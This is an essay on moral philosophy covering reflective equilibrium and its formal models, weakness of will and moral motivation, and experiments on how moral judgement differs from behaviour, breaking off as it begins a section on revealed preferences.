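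Suppose our rule is that whatever has been true of every observed case will be true of the next one. From this rule we infer that the next emerald will be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is grue, so the rule also implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Nobody accepts this, so we have to restrict the rule. In other cases we give up the inference instead. Many gamblers think black is due after five reds, but some change their minds when they notice that earlier spins do not affect later ones.

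John Rawls, an American political philosopher, proposed something similar for ethics in 1951. He started from the judgements that competent judges make about particular conflicts of interest. A competent judge is reasonably intelligent, knows the relevant facts and can imagine other people's interests. Rawls counted only judgements that the judge felt sure of, had nothing to gain from, and did not make by consciously applying a principle. He then looked for principles that would yield the same verdicts. When a principle conflicted with a verdict, he usually revised the principle, though he counted it in a principle's favour if competent judges gave up their verdict when they saw the conflict.

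In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls named the method and made it more flexible. A considered judgement is one that a person makes with confidence under conditions that favour good judgement. It can be about a single case or as general as a principle. Rawls treated a few of these judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points.

Rawls also distinguished two kinds of equilibrium, which he later called narrow and wide. In narrow equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best fit the judgements she already has and adjusts the few that don't fit. Wide equilibrium requires her to consider every plausible rival set of principles and the arguments for each. This may change her views radically, though Rawls doubted that anyone could consider them all.

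Norman Daniels gave the standard account of wide reflective equilibrium in 1979. It has three inputs, any of which a person can revise: considered judgements, moral principles, and background theories about topics such as human psychology, personal identity and the role of morality in society. Daniels added that the background theories must have some support besides the judgements that the principles were meant to fit. Otherwise the theories only restate those judgements, and a principle gains no further support by agreeing with them.

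### The procedure

1. Collect the person's moral judgements.
2. Discard those she made under bad conditions, for example when she was frightened, badly informed or stood to gain.
3. Propose principles that would explain the rest.
4. Look for cases in which a principle conflicts with a judgement.
5. Revise the principle or the judgement, depending on which she finds more credible on reflection.
6. Bring in background theories, rival principles and the arguments for and against them.
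7. Repeat until she sees no reason to change anything.

Rawls also excluded judgements that a person makes with hesitation. Knight objects that this can entrench a distorted outlook. He describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint, hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. If this person excludes his hesitant judgements at the start, he loses the ones that reflection might have strengthened.

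### Two rounds with the trolley cases

Suppose Ana and Ben are both confident that the bystander should turn the trolley, that he should not push the large man off the bridge, and that the surgeon should not kill the healthy patient, even if nobody would find out. Ana also thinks that the bystander should leave the trolley alone if the one person on the side track is her brother. She sets this judgement aside because she has too much to lose from the other answer.

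In the first round, they both consider the principle "save the greater number". It fits their verdict about the switch but conflicts with their other two verdicts. They are surer of those two than of the principle, so they change the principle to "save the greater number, except by killing someone as a means". This fits all three verdicts. If they stopped here, they would be in narrow equilibrium.

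In the second round, they consider the loop case. Both think the bystander should turn the trolley, but their new principle forbids it because it would save the five by hitting the one person. They also read Singer's argument that people object to pushing because they evolved an aversion to violence at close range.

Ana decides that she approved of turning the trolley in the loop case only because it looks so much like the switch case. She changes that verdict and keeps the principle. Singer's argument does not persuade her, because she objects to using a person's death, whether or not anybody has to push him.

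Ben is more confident in his verdict about the loop. He reasons that if using someone's death is acceptable there, it cannot be what makes pushing wrong. The main difference left is physical force, and he agrees with Singer that force is morally irrelevant. So he gives up his verdict about pushing and returns to the original principle. Under that principle, the surgeon should also kill the patient if nobody will find out. Ben accepts this, and explains his reluctance as a habit that is useful in real hospitals, where people do find out.

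| | Before the second revision | Ana's final position | Ben's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turn | Turn | Turn |
| Loop | Turn | Do not turn | Turn |
| Footbridge | Do not push | Do not push | Push |
| Transplant | Do not kill | Do not kill | Kill |
| Principle | Save the greater number, except by killing someone as a means | Save the greater number, except by killing someone as a means | Save the greater number |

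Both final positions are coherent. Each principle implies all four verdicts that go with it, and both people considered the same cases and the same psychology.

Ben's belief that force is morally irrelevant does not come from an experiment, so Berker's objection to Singer applies here. If Ben holds that belief only because he already wants to save the greater number, it lacks the independent support that Daniels requires, and Singer's argument gives Ben's principle no extra support.

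### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's position consists of her commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The program gives each position a score:

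Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

A is account, S is systematicity and F is faithfulness. The three weights α cannot be negative and add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. It is 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of sentences, counting each sentence and its negation as one. D is the sum of the penalties, which are 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each implication that the person has not accepted.

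Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1.

Faithfulness measures how many initial commitments the person has kept. The formula is the same as for account, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed. She can add new commitments without penalty.

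The program first keeps the commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. Then it keeps that theory fixed and chooses the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. No step can lower the score and the number of possible positions is finite, so the process always stops. It may stop below the highest possible score, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

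We can score the trolley positions this way. The six sentences are the four verdicts and the two principles. Ana and Ben each end with one principle that implies everything they accept, so both score 1 for account and for systematicity. They differ only in faithfulness. If we count the verdict about the loop among their initial commitments, Ana has reversed one of these and Ben has reversed two. Her faithfulness is 1 − (1/6)², or about 0.97, and his is 1 − (2/6)², or about 0.89. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. With these weights, Ana's total is 0.997 and Ben's is 0.989.

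This small advantage depends on what we put on the initial list. Suppose Ben persuades us that the verdict about pushing was never a considered judgement, because evolution distorted it. If we take that verdict off the list, Ana and Ben have each reversed one initial commitment, and their scores are equal.

The weights matter too. Ana could have kept her verdict about the loop while also accepting the principle that contradicts it. Her score for faithfulness would then rise by 1/36 and her score for account would fall by 1/36, so by this measure she should give up the verdict only if account has more weight than faithfulness. The American philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method is too conservative, but Beisbart and colleagues say that this also depends on the weights. Michael DePaul, who thinks that reflection may end in something like a moral conversion, would presumably give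 faithfulness no weight. Besides a high score, Beisbart and colleagues require the theory and the commitments in an equilibrium to be consistent with each other, which rules out keeping both the verdict and the principle.

Their model is closest to narrow equilibrium because it has no separate place for background theories, although its list of arguments can include some that depend on such theories. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, whereas Ben was much surer about the loop than about the bridge.

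### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on an example with seven sentences. One set of initial commitments contained a contradiction, which the program removed by dropping the commitment that was hardest to combine with the others. Another set was evenly balanced between two incompatible principles. This set had two equally good final positions, and a random choice determined which one the program reached.

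They then ran the program from 500 random starting points. In 95% of these runs it reached a position with the highest possible score. In 75% of those positions the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call full reflective equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random in their original examples, the figures were 88% and 65%.

A later technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four variants of the model, including the original. All four were good at producing consistent positions, but the share of full equilibria was rather low. The results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that no variant was best overall.

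Later simulations with the original model tested whether people with different starting points would come to agree. They used thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two random sets of initial commitments. Among pairs where each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, about a quarter reached the same one. But the share of pairs with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

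In another test, the program started from every possible set of commitments on a topic. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. So the method eliminates most positions. But on every topic tested, each sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which simulated people consider one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a list of features that are present or absent. A principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new typical case or change the limit.

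Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that everyone would always reach an equilibrium, but communities of ten people rarely reached the same one. To agree, they needed a lot in common, such as the same initial principle, intuitions and way of handling conflicts, and sometimes even that was not enough. Part of the reason is that there are many possible equilibria. With five features there are 128, so two people who each reached one at random would match less than 1% of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities, when they agree, do so largely because their members talk to one another, which the people in the simulations did not do.

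In both models, no sentence or verdict is true or false. The simulations can therefore show whether the method makes people more consistent or more likely to agree, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

### Coherent prejudice

Brandt objected in 1979 that coherent beliefs may still be fiction. He argued that neither holding a belief firmly at the start nor fitting it together with other such beliefs makes it credible. Singer and the British philosopher R. M. Hare also suspected that considered judgements often express prejudice.

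Goodman's version has the same problem. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook which taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. The textbook's author apparently accepted both the rule and the inferences that fit it, so it is hard to say on Goodman's account why he was unjustified.

The usual reply is that wide equilibrium requires much more than this. If the textbook writer had studied probability theory, he would have found a conflict. Similarly, if someone approves of slavery because he thinks the enslaved people cannot run their own lives, evidence can refute that belief. This is a good reply when a prejudice depends on a factual mistake. But a man may simply think that the interests of his own people matter more than those of outsiders. That view contains no factual mistake for science to correct,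 and if arguments about fairness do not move him either, he can reach wide equilibrium with his prejudice intact.

Singer's other complaint is that the wide version is almost empty. If he produces evidence that some intuitions are unreliable, its defenders add the evidence to their background theories and say they are still using reflective equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, has conceded much of this, but he replies that the method does exclude deciding in advance that one class of judgements is already justified or that another class should not count. So it excludes Singer's 1974 proposal that we forget all our particular moral judgements. But the method gives little guidance about which side of a conflict to revise, as Ana and Ben discovered.

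### Bad starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a more radical objection in 2010. They imagined someone who judges that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He is calm and confident, and has nothing to gain from the judgement, so it passes Rawls's tests. He then follows the method perfectly and ends with principles that support random killing. Kelly and McGrath think his conclusion is still unreasonable. We could avoid this result by allowing only judgements he is already justified in holding, but then the most important part of the work, deciding which judgements are justified, happens before the method starts.

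Knight compares this man to a scientist so committed to creationism that her findings are unreasonable even though she appears to follow scientific procedure. Nobody concludes from her case that the procedure is worthless. Yuri Cath suggests that someone whose starting point is so different from ours may not be unreasonable in reaching such a strange conclusion. Scanlon says that we can agree that a person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without agreeing that he is justified in accepting the result.

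Scanlon's reply seems the best of these, but he accepts that following the method is not enough to justify a moral belief. The starting judgements need some credibility of their own. An earlier survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a view that makes this requirement explicit by treating moral intuitions as foundations. They support other beliefs without first needing support from them, although we may still have to revise them. The method can then correct errors in judgements that are mostly sound, but if most of the judgements are wrong, it may only make the errors more consistent.

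### More than one equilibrium

Ana and Ben began with the same verdicts but ended up disagreeing about whether to push a man to his death. One person may also reach different equilibria at different times. Rawls left open whether there is a unique equilibrium, either for everyone or for a single person. In 1974 he called the search for equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

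If Rawls was right about that, Ana and Ben may each have described their own moral outlook accurately, and some constructivists could say that both are right. According to realists, at most one of them is right about pushing. If they can find nothing to favour either position, neither should be more than 50% confident in their own.

Scanlon recommends that people in this situation go back to where they diverged. Ana and Ben both thought at first that the bystander should turn the trolley in the loop case, but Ana gave this up because she thought she had carried it over from the switch case. Ben may have carried it over too, without noticing. He could test this by imagining he had heard about the loop case first. If they still find no mistake on either side, Scanlon thinks they should accept that two conflicting views can be equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism,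 because it is still a judgement about how good the reasons for each view are. This is a reasonable view of justification, but it does not settle what the bystander on the bridge should do.

### Why the inputs are judgements

The method starts from what people judge that they or others ought to do, not from what they want or choose. This is also true of its more empirical versions. For a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. They asked for people's views rather than observing their behaviour. Some researchers now propose similar methods for deciding how AI systems should act.

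Suppose we used people's choices as inputs instead of their opinions. Ana keeps the wallet, and so do most of the people we observe. The principle that best fits their behaviour might be that people may keep what they find when nobody is looking. Ana thinks this principle is false, but her opinion is no longer an input, so it doesn't count against the principle.

We would also lose most of the ways of recognising a mistake. Rawls discards judgements that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain, but people make many of their choices under these conditions. Someone can withdraw a judgement when she sees that it conflicts with a better one, but the most she can do about a past choice is judge that it was wrong, and we have excluded such judgements. Finally, people make moral judgements about situations they will never face, such as a surgeon's decision or a runaway trolley, so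 they have made no choices that could replace these judgements.

The method therefore needs a source of information that an observer of behaviour lacks. It also ends with a judgement, not an action. Ana could complete every step, conclude that she ought to return the wallet, and still keep the money.

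## How moral judgement leads to action, and how often it fails to

Suppose Ana has concluded that she ought to return the wallet. Internalists think this conclusion must give her some motivation to return it, even if she wants the money more. Externalists think it will move her only if she also has a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right or to spare the owner a loss. Nearly everyone has desires like these, so both sides expect people to be motivated most of the time to do what they think they ought to do.

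### The amoralist

Externalists think there could be an amoralist, someone who judges that she ought to return the wallet and does not care at all. Internalists have to say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. Hare suggested that people like her put "ought" in inverted commas, and mean only that others would say they ought to do it. Some cynics probably do talk this way. But suppose everyone around the amoralist believes that people may keep what they find, and she argues that they ought to return it. She can't be reporting their opinion, and she may still not care.

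Depression is a more familiar problem for internalists. A depressed man may believe as firmly as ever that he ought to visit his sick mother, yet feel no inclination to get out of bed. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defended the weaker claim that anyone who judges that she ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. The depressed man is consistent with this claim if his illness has made him practically irrational. But under the weaker claim, a complete lack of motivation no longer proves that someone hasn't made the judgement.

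Externalists can also reply to Hume's argument that moral judgements cannot come from reason alone. If Ana's judgement moves her to act only with the help of a separate desire, the judgement could be an ordinary belief.

Smith objected that externalists cannot properly explain how good people respond to argument. Suppose Ben thinks he may keep a wallet he has found, and a friend convinces him he ought to return it. If Ben is a good person, his motivation will normally change with his judgement. To explain this, an externalist seems to have to say that Ben has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought someone who acted only from that desire would be making a fetish of morality, because good people care directly about honesty and about the owner. But a good person could surely have both kinds of concern, and a desire to do whatever is right is useful when she does not yet know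 what that is.

Kauppinen thinks that internalism is roughly true of intuitions and externalism of considered beliefs. On his account, a moral intuition is an emotional experience, such as guilt or anger felt from a standpoint that other reasonable people could share, and it motivates without any further desire. A moral belief is something a person relies on in her reasoning, and she can get it from an argument or from someone she trusts without feeling anything.

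He then gives three explanations of why motivation usually follows belief. Often an intuition causes both. In other cases, the person clearly understands what she commits herself to by saying that she ought to do something, and if she is rational, this understanding moves her. Finally, she may have only a weak grasp of what "ought" means, and be moved by a desire to do the right thing, whatever it is. Only this last kind of motivation looks like Smith's fetish.

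Kauppinen's account explains a good deal, including why a statistic about famine moves people less than a photograph does. But Kauppinen protects part of it by reclassifying difficult cases. If a psychopath with no moral feelings has the intuition that murder is worse than lying, Kauppinen calls it a social intuition about what other people would disapprove of, not a moral one. That resembles Hare's "inverted commas" reply, so the dispute about amoralists has only moved from beliefs to intuitions.

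### Davidson's puzzle

Ana isn't an amoralist. She has some motivation to return the wallet, but she keeps it anyway. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) why such cases are puzzling. He found three claims plausible, although they seem inconsistent with each other.

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
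2. If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse, while believing that they are free to do what they judge to be better.

The second claim implies that if Ana judges it better to return the wallet, she wants to return it more than she wants to keep it. The first claim implies that she will then not intentionally keep it. But according to the third claim, people do intentionally act against their judgement of what is better.

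"Better" here means better overall, not morally better. If Ana thinks that morality requires her to return the wallet but that keeping it would be better overall, her case doesn't raise Davidson's puzzle. Weakness of will can also lead people towards duty and away from pleasure. In Davidson's example, a man has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he feels so strongly that he ought to brush them that he gets up.

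Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgements. Someone can accept that a falling barometer makes rain likely and still think it won't rain, because of other evidence. Similarly, Ana can judge that returning the wallet is better in the light of all her reasons without judging unconditionally that it is better. Davidson took the second claim to be only about unconditional judgements, so on his account Ana unconditionally judges that keeping the wallet is better, and acts on that. She is irrational because this judgement goes against her reasons taken together, but she doesn't contradict herself.

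But people seem able to act against unconditional judgements too. Ana might think, without qualification, that it is better to return the wallet, but still keep it. Davidson has to deny that this is possible.

Others reject one of the three claims. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the third. He argues that nobody willingly does what he believes to be worse, and that pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near. On this view, Ana changes her mind for a moment when she sees the money. Hare thought that somebody who fails to do what she says she ought to either cannot help it or does not fully mean what she says. Some cases are like that, but the British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often give in to temptation calmly. At a formal dinner with one portion of dessert for each guest, a man may help himself to two without grabbing or losing control.

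Huemer in effect rejects the first claim. In *Moral Motivation*, a post based on his book, he argues that a moral judgement can move someone by itself, and that judgements and desires are too different in kind for their strength to be measured on a common scale. So Ana has no strongest motive that she must act on, and keeping the wallet is weak because she acts against a judgement that reason produced. This makes weakness of will possible, but it doesn't explain why Ana keeps the wallet while someone with the same judgement and the same desire returns the one he found.

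It seems best to reject the second claim, as the philosopher Alfred Mele does. People usually want an option more when they think it is better, but how much they want it also depends on things that needn't affect their judgement, such as how close the option is and how vividly they imagine it. An externalist can easily accept this, and so can an internalist who thinks that Ana's judgement gives her some motivation, but not necessarily her strongest motivation.

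### Money and another person's pain

To find a clear case of weakness of will, a researcher has to know what a person thought she ought to do at the time, what she did, and that she could have done otherwise. Few experiments measure even the first two in the same person.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 volunteers £20 and told them that another participant was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and £1 stopped it completely. At the end, a random draw would multiply any remaining money by up to ten. The volunteers met the other participant, who was really working for the researchers, felt a mild shock, and watched a video of the other person's hand after each decision. The videos showed real shocks, but the researchers had recorded them earlier.

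All 20 volunteers kept some of the money, £12.52 on average, so they spent about 37p on each shock. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Of 88 other people who were told about both versions, 74% predicted that people would cause less harm when the shocks were real.

It is doubtful that real money fully explains the difference, although FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that it has an influence imaginary money lacks. In their next study, fifteen people went through nearly the whole procedure, including meeting the other participant and feeling the mild shock, but the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. Two intermediate versions, a longer description and a computer task, gave results in between. So the difference may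 have come less from real money than from how the researchers posed the choice. People who read the short description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to protect someone or keep it at his expense. The full task divided this into 20 small decisions, and saving 60p on a single shock may not feel like hurting a person for money.

The experiment also complicates Kauppinen's account. The volunteers who met the other participant and watched his hand jerk experienced the harm far more vividly than those who read a paragraph, but they did less to prevent it. Perhaps the procedure also made the money more vivid.

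These results show that people are bad at predicting what they and others will do, but not that anyone acted against her own judgement, because the researchers did not ask the volunteers what they thought they ought to do. Someone who spent 37p per shock may have thought that was a fair compromise.

### Trolley choices with real victims

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which 192 students each stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know this. Only 16% of them let the timer run out, while 34% of the 83 students who read about the same situation said they would.

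So people do not always behave worse in reality than in hypothetical cases, at least by a utilitarian standard. In FeldmanHall's study, real conditions led people to cause more pain for their own benefit. In this study, people had nothing to gain, and more of them chose the smaller total amount of pain when the choice was real.

The students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley cases. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical mouse case, but they were not detectably more likely to press it in the real one. Critics replied that an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. Bostyn (2019) and a co-author accepted this and said that their study had too few participants to test the difference properly. Students who approved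 more of such sacrifices in the dilemmas did, however, have fewer doubts about their real decision and feel less uncomfortable making it.

Bostyn's team later used people instead of mice. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person, and this time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, although Bostyn describes the connection as very modest in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

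Each participant then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Someone who first let the pair receive the shock and then redirected it to the single person may have been following one principle throughout, that nobody should suffer twice while someone else is spared. An observer might think instead that he had no settled view, or that he had once failed to act on it. Other participants gave reasons that standard discussions of trolley cases leave out, such as that pain is easier to bear in company.

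### Flipping a coin to seem fair

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues measured judgement and behaviour in the same people in *In a very different voice* (1997). Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant, who did not exist. One task could earn her raffle tickets and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

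In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped one, and nine of those ten got the better task. With a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting it is about 1%. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task, so flipping made no difference to the result.

Perhaps the students fooled themselves, for example by deciding which side meant what only after the coin had landed. In a later paper, *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson's team labelled the coin to prevent this, but the results were still unfair. They became fair when the researchers used a mirror to make participants more self-aware. However, when nobody had drawn attention to moral standards beforehand, more self-awareness led to less moral behaviour, and participants adjusted their standards to fit what they had done. Researchers who ask people for their moral views after they have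 acted may therefore underestimate how often people act against their own views.

Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether people had misreported the coin flip because they did not have social standards clearly enough in mind, and found no support for this. Another research group's paper, also called *Moral hypocrisy*, reports three studies with 256 people who had to divide money. People were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. If so, their behaviour differs from ordinary weakness of will. Someone who agrees to flip a coin because she can ignore the result has planned to cheat, whereas Ana may have fully intended to return the wallet until she counted the money.

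### Professors, cars and films

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) tested whether ethicists act on their moral judgements more reliably than other professors. It surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records of behaviour. Ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them.

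| | Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but not much less likely to have recently eaten one. Among ethicists, 60% condemned it and 37% had recently done it. These figures do not prove that any ethicist acted against her own judgement, because they add up to less than 100%, so the ethicists who ate meat could all have been people who saw nothing wrong with it. That complete consistency would be surprising, but only data on individuals could rule it out. The results for individuals were mixed. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest connection between opinion and behaviour for voting and the weakest for charity.

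Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found a different kind of gap in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy various cars. The median was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers, but 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save a larger number of pedestrians.

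Nobody in these surveys bought a car, so the answers don't show people acting against their judgement, though some would call them hypocritical. A mother can also consistently think it would be best if every car minimised deaths, without thinking that she must put her daughter in such a car while her neighbours drive the other kind. To find a conflict between her judgement and her preference, the researchers would have had to ask what she thought she ought to buy.

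Other studies follow people's choices over time. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman, in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), examined four months of records from an online DVD rental company. They distinguished "should" films, such as documentaries, from "want" films, such as action films. Customers kept the "should" films longer, presumably because they kept putting off watching them. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if the first one rented was more of a "should" film than the second, though this effect was small, an increase of 1.3% on a baseline of 12%. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service, so some of them may simply have been learning to predict what they would feel like watching. Watching documentaries is also not a moral duty, which limits what the study can show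 about moral judgement.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) mainly studied language models in *Knowing But Not Doing*, but they also compared people's stated values with their choices. They recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed attention checks. Participants first rated how much they resembled people with various values, such as tradition, security and concern for others. For each of about 110 everyday problems, they then chose one of four responses, each meant to express a different value. The correlation between the group's average ratings and its average choices was 0.41.

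Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but it is weak evidence of one. The correlation of 0.41 covers only ten values, so it is compatible with an underlying correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. When a problem was repeated with the responses in a different order, participants gave the same answer only about 69% of the time. They may also have chosen a response because it seemed likely to work. In one problem, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. She could propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, or remind him of the traditions they had promised to uphold. A participant who cares a great deal about tradition might still suggest the meeting. Participants also only said what they would do, as did the people who read about the mice.

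### Huckleberry Finn

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Mark Twain's novel to argue that people's behaviour can be better than their moral judgements, although these studies are easy to interpret as showing the opposite.

As Huck and Jim travel down the Mississippi toward the free states, Huck's conscience troubles him, because he believes he is helping to steal Jim from Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When Huck meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he can't do it, and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

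According to Bennett, Huck's morality conflicts with his sympathy for Jim. All the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in, but he protects him anyway. This is a clear case of weakness of will, and Huck acts well because of it. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who admitted that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for going through with it. Himmler's morality was far worse than Huck's, and he urged his men to follow it against their human sympathies.

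Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to check their principles, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium uses judgements about cases. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always override principle. A father who cannot bear to hear his daughter cry may keep her from a vaccination she needs. Huck never uses his sympathy to check his principles. He could have concluded that his principles about slaves were wrong, but he decides that doing right is too much trouble and that from now on he will do whatever is handiest.

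How much credit Huck deserves depends on what moved him. Nomy Arpaly argues that he deserves credit if he responds to the features of Jim's situation that make it right to help, whatever he believes about them. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, objects that this view would also give credit to Silas, an imaginary psychopath who is obsessed with pain and wants to stop it the way someone might want to pop every purple balloon he sees. Coetsee thinks that Huck, unlike Silas, experiences Jim's situation as directing him to help, as a jazz pianist can feel that one chord calls for another without knowing any theory of harmony. Kauppinen similarly thinks that betraying Jim doesn't seem right to Huck, although Huck believes it is.

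If they are correct, Huck has two conflicting moral attitudes, and he states one but acts on the other. A researcher who compared his stated principles with his behaviour would conclude that he had failed to live up to his morals, even though his behaviour is the better guide to what he ought to do.

### Whether people ever held the judgement

Someone who accepts Hare's view could reply that people who fail to act on a judgement never really held it. This can explain several of these results. In FeldmanHall's study, the people who said they would give up the money never had to do so, and none of those who kept it said they shouldn't. A professor can also condemn eating meat on a questionnaire without having to give it up, so some of the ethicists may have been stating a view they only half believed.

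The mirror's effect is harder to explain in this way. If Batson's participants had never accepted that they ought to assign the tasks fairly, it is hard to see why looking at themselves would have made them fairer. The mirror had this effect only when the researchers had already drawn attention to moral standards, which suggests that it led participants to act on a standard they already had rather than gave them a new one. The customers who rented documentaries are also harder to explain, because they did more than express an opinion. They ordered the films and then left them unwatched. One could still reply that they changed their minds, or that they never thought they ought to watch the films.

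Huck Finn is the hardest case for the reply, which implies that he didn't really believe he ought to turn Jim in. Yet he set out to do it, felt guilty when he failed, and explained his failure as weakness.

More generally, if failing to act is enough to prove that somebody didn't hold a judgement, then by definition nobody can act against her judgement, and no experiment could find a person who does. We would still need a word for what Ana thinks when she keeps the wallet, hides it from her sister and lies awake feeling guilty. The reply is more useful if we look for other evidence of what she judges. She might criticise a friend who did the same thing. Or, before the money tempts her, she might ask her sister to post the wallet, which would make little sense if she saw nothing wrong with keeping it.

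None of these signs is conclusive. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may feel guilty when he dances at his own wedding, years after he stopped believing it.

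## What choices reveal and what they leave open

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. Purchases are easier to measure than guilt or private judgement, because shops record them. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based only on their purchases, which he hoped would free economics from guesses about psychology.

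### How choices become a ranking

A person's choices have to be consistent before anyone can turn them into a ranking. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that, ties aside, someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Ana has found a wallet and can keep it, post it to its owner or take it to the police. If she posts it when she could do any of the three, she would violate the axiom by keeping it on a day when the police station is shut and she can only post it or keep it.

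If a person satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference in every choice from two or three options, her choices from pairs form a ranking. Suppose she chooses x over y, and y over z. When all three are available, she can't choose y, because she has chosen x over it, and she can't choose z, because she has chosen y over it. So she chooses x, and she must then also choose x when only x and z are available.

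Shoppers choose from what they can afford, so they never face every pair and triple of options. Three of their purchases can form a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, even if no two of them conflict. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that ruling out circles of every length is enough to ensure that the purchases fit a single ranking.

Economists often attach numbers to a ranking, but if the ranking is all they have, only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 7 and 1. If Ana keeps the wallet, we learn that she ranks keeping it above returning it, but not by how much.

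A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Timur Kuran, in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), distinguishes two meanings of the claim that actions reveal preferences. It is a truism that a man who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not. It does not follow that he wants a new government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, Ana would rather keep the wallet than return it, but she may not think that keeping it is all right.

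### Two people who make the same choice

A small model shows how far apart two people's judgements can be when their choices are identical. Each option has a total,

total = desire + w × felt duty,

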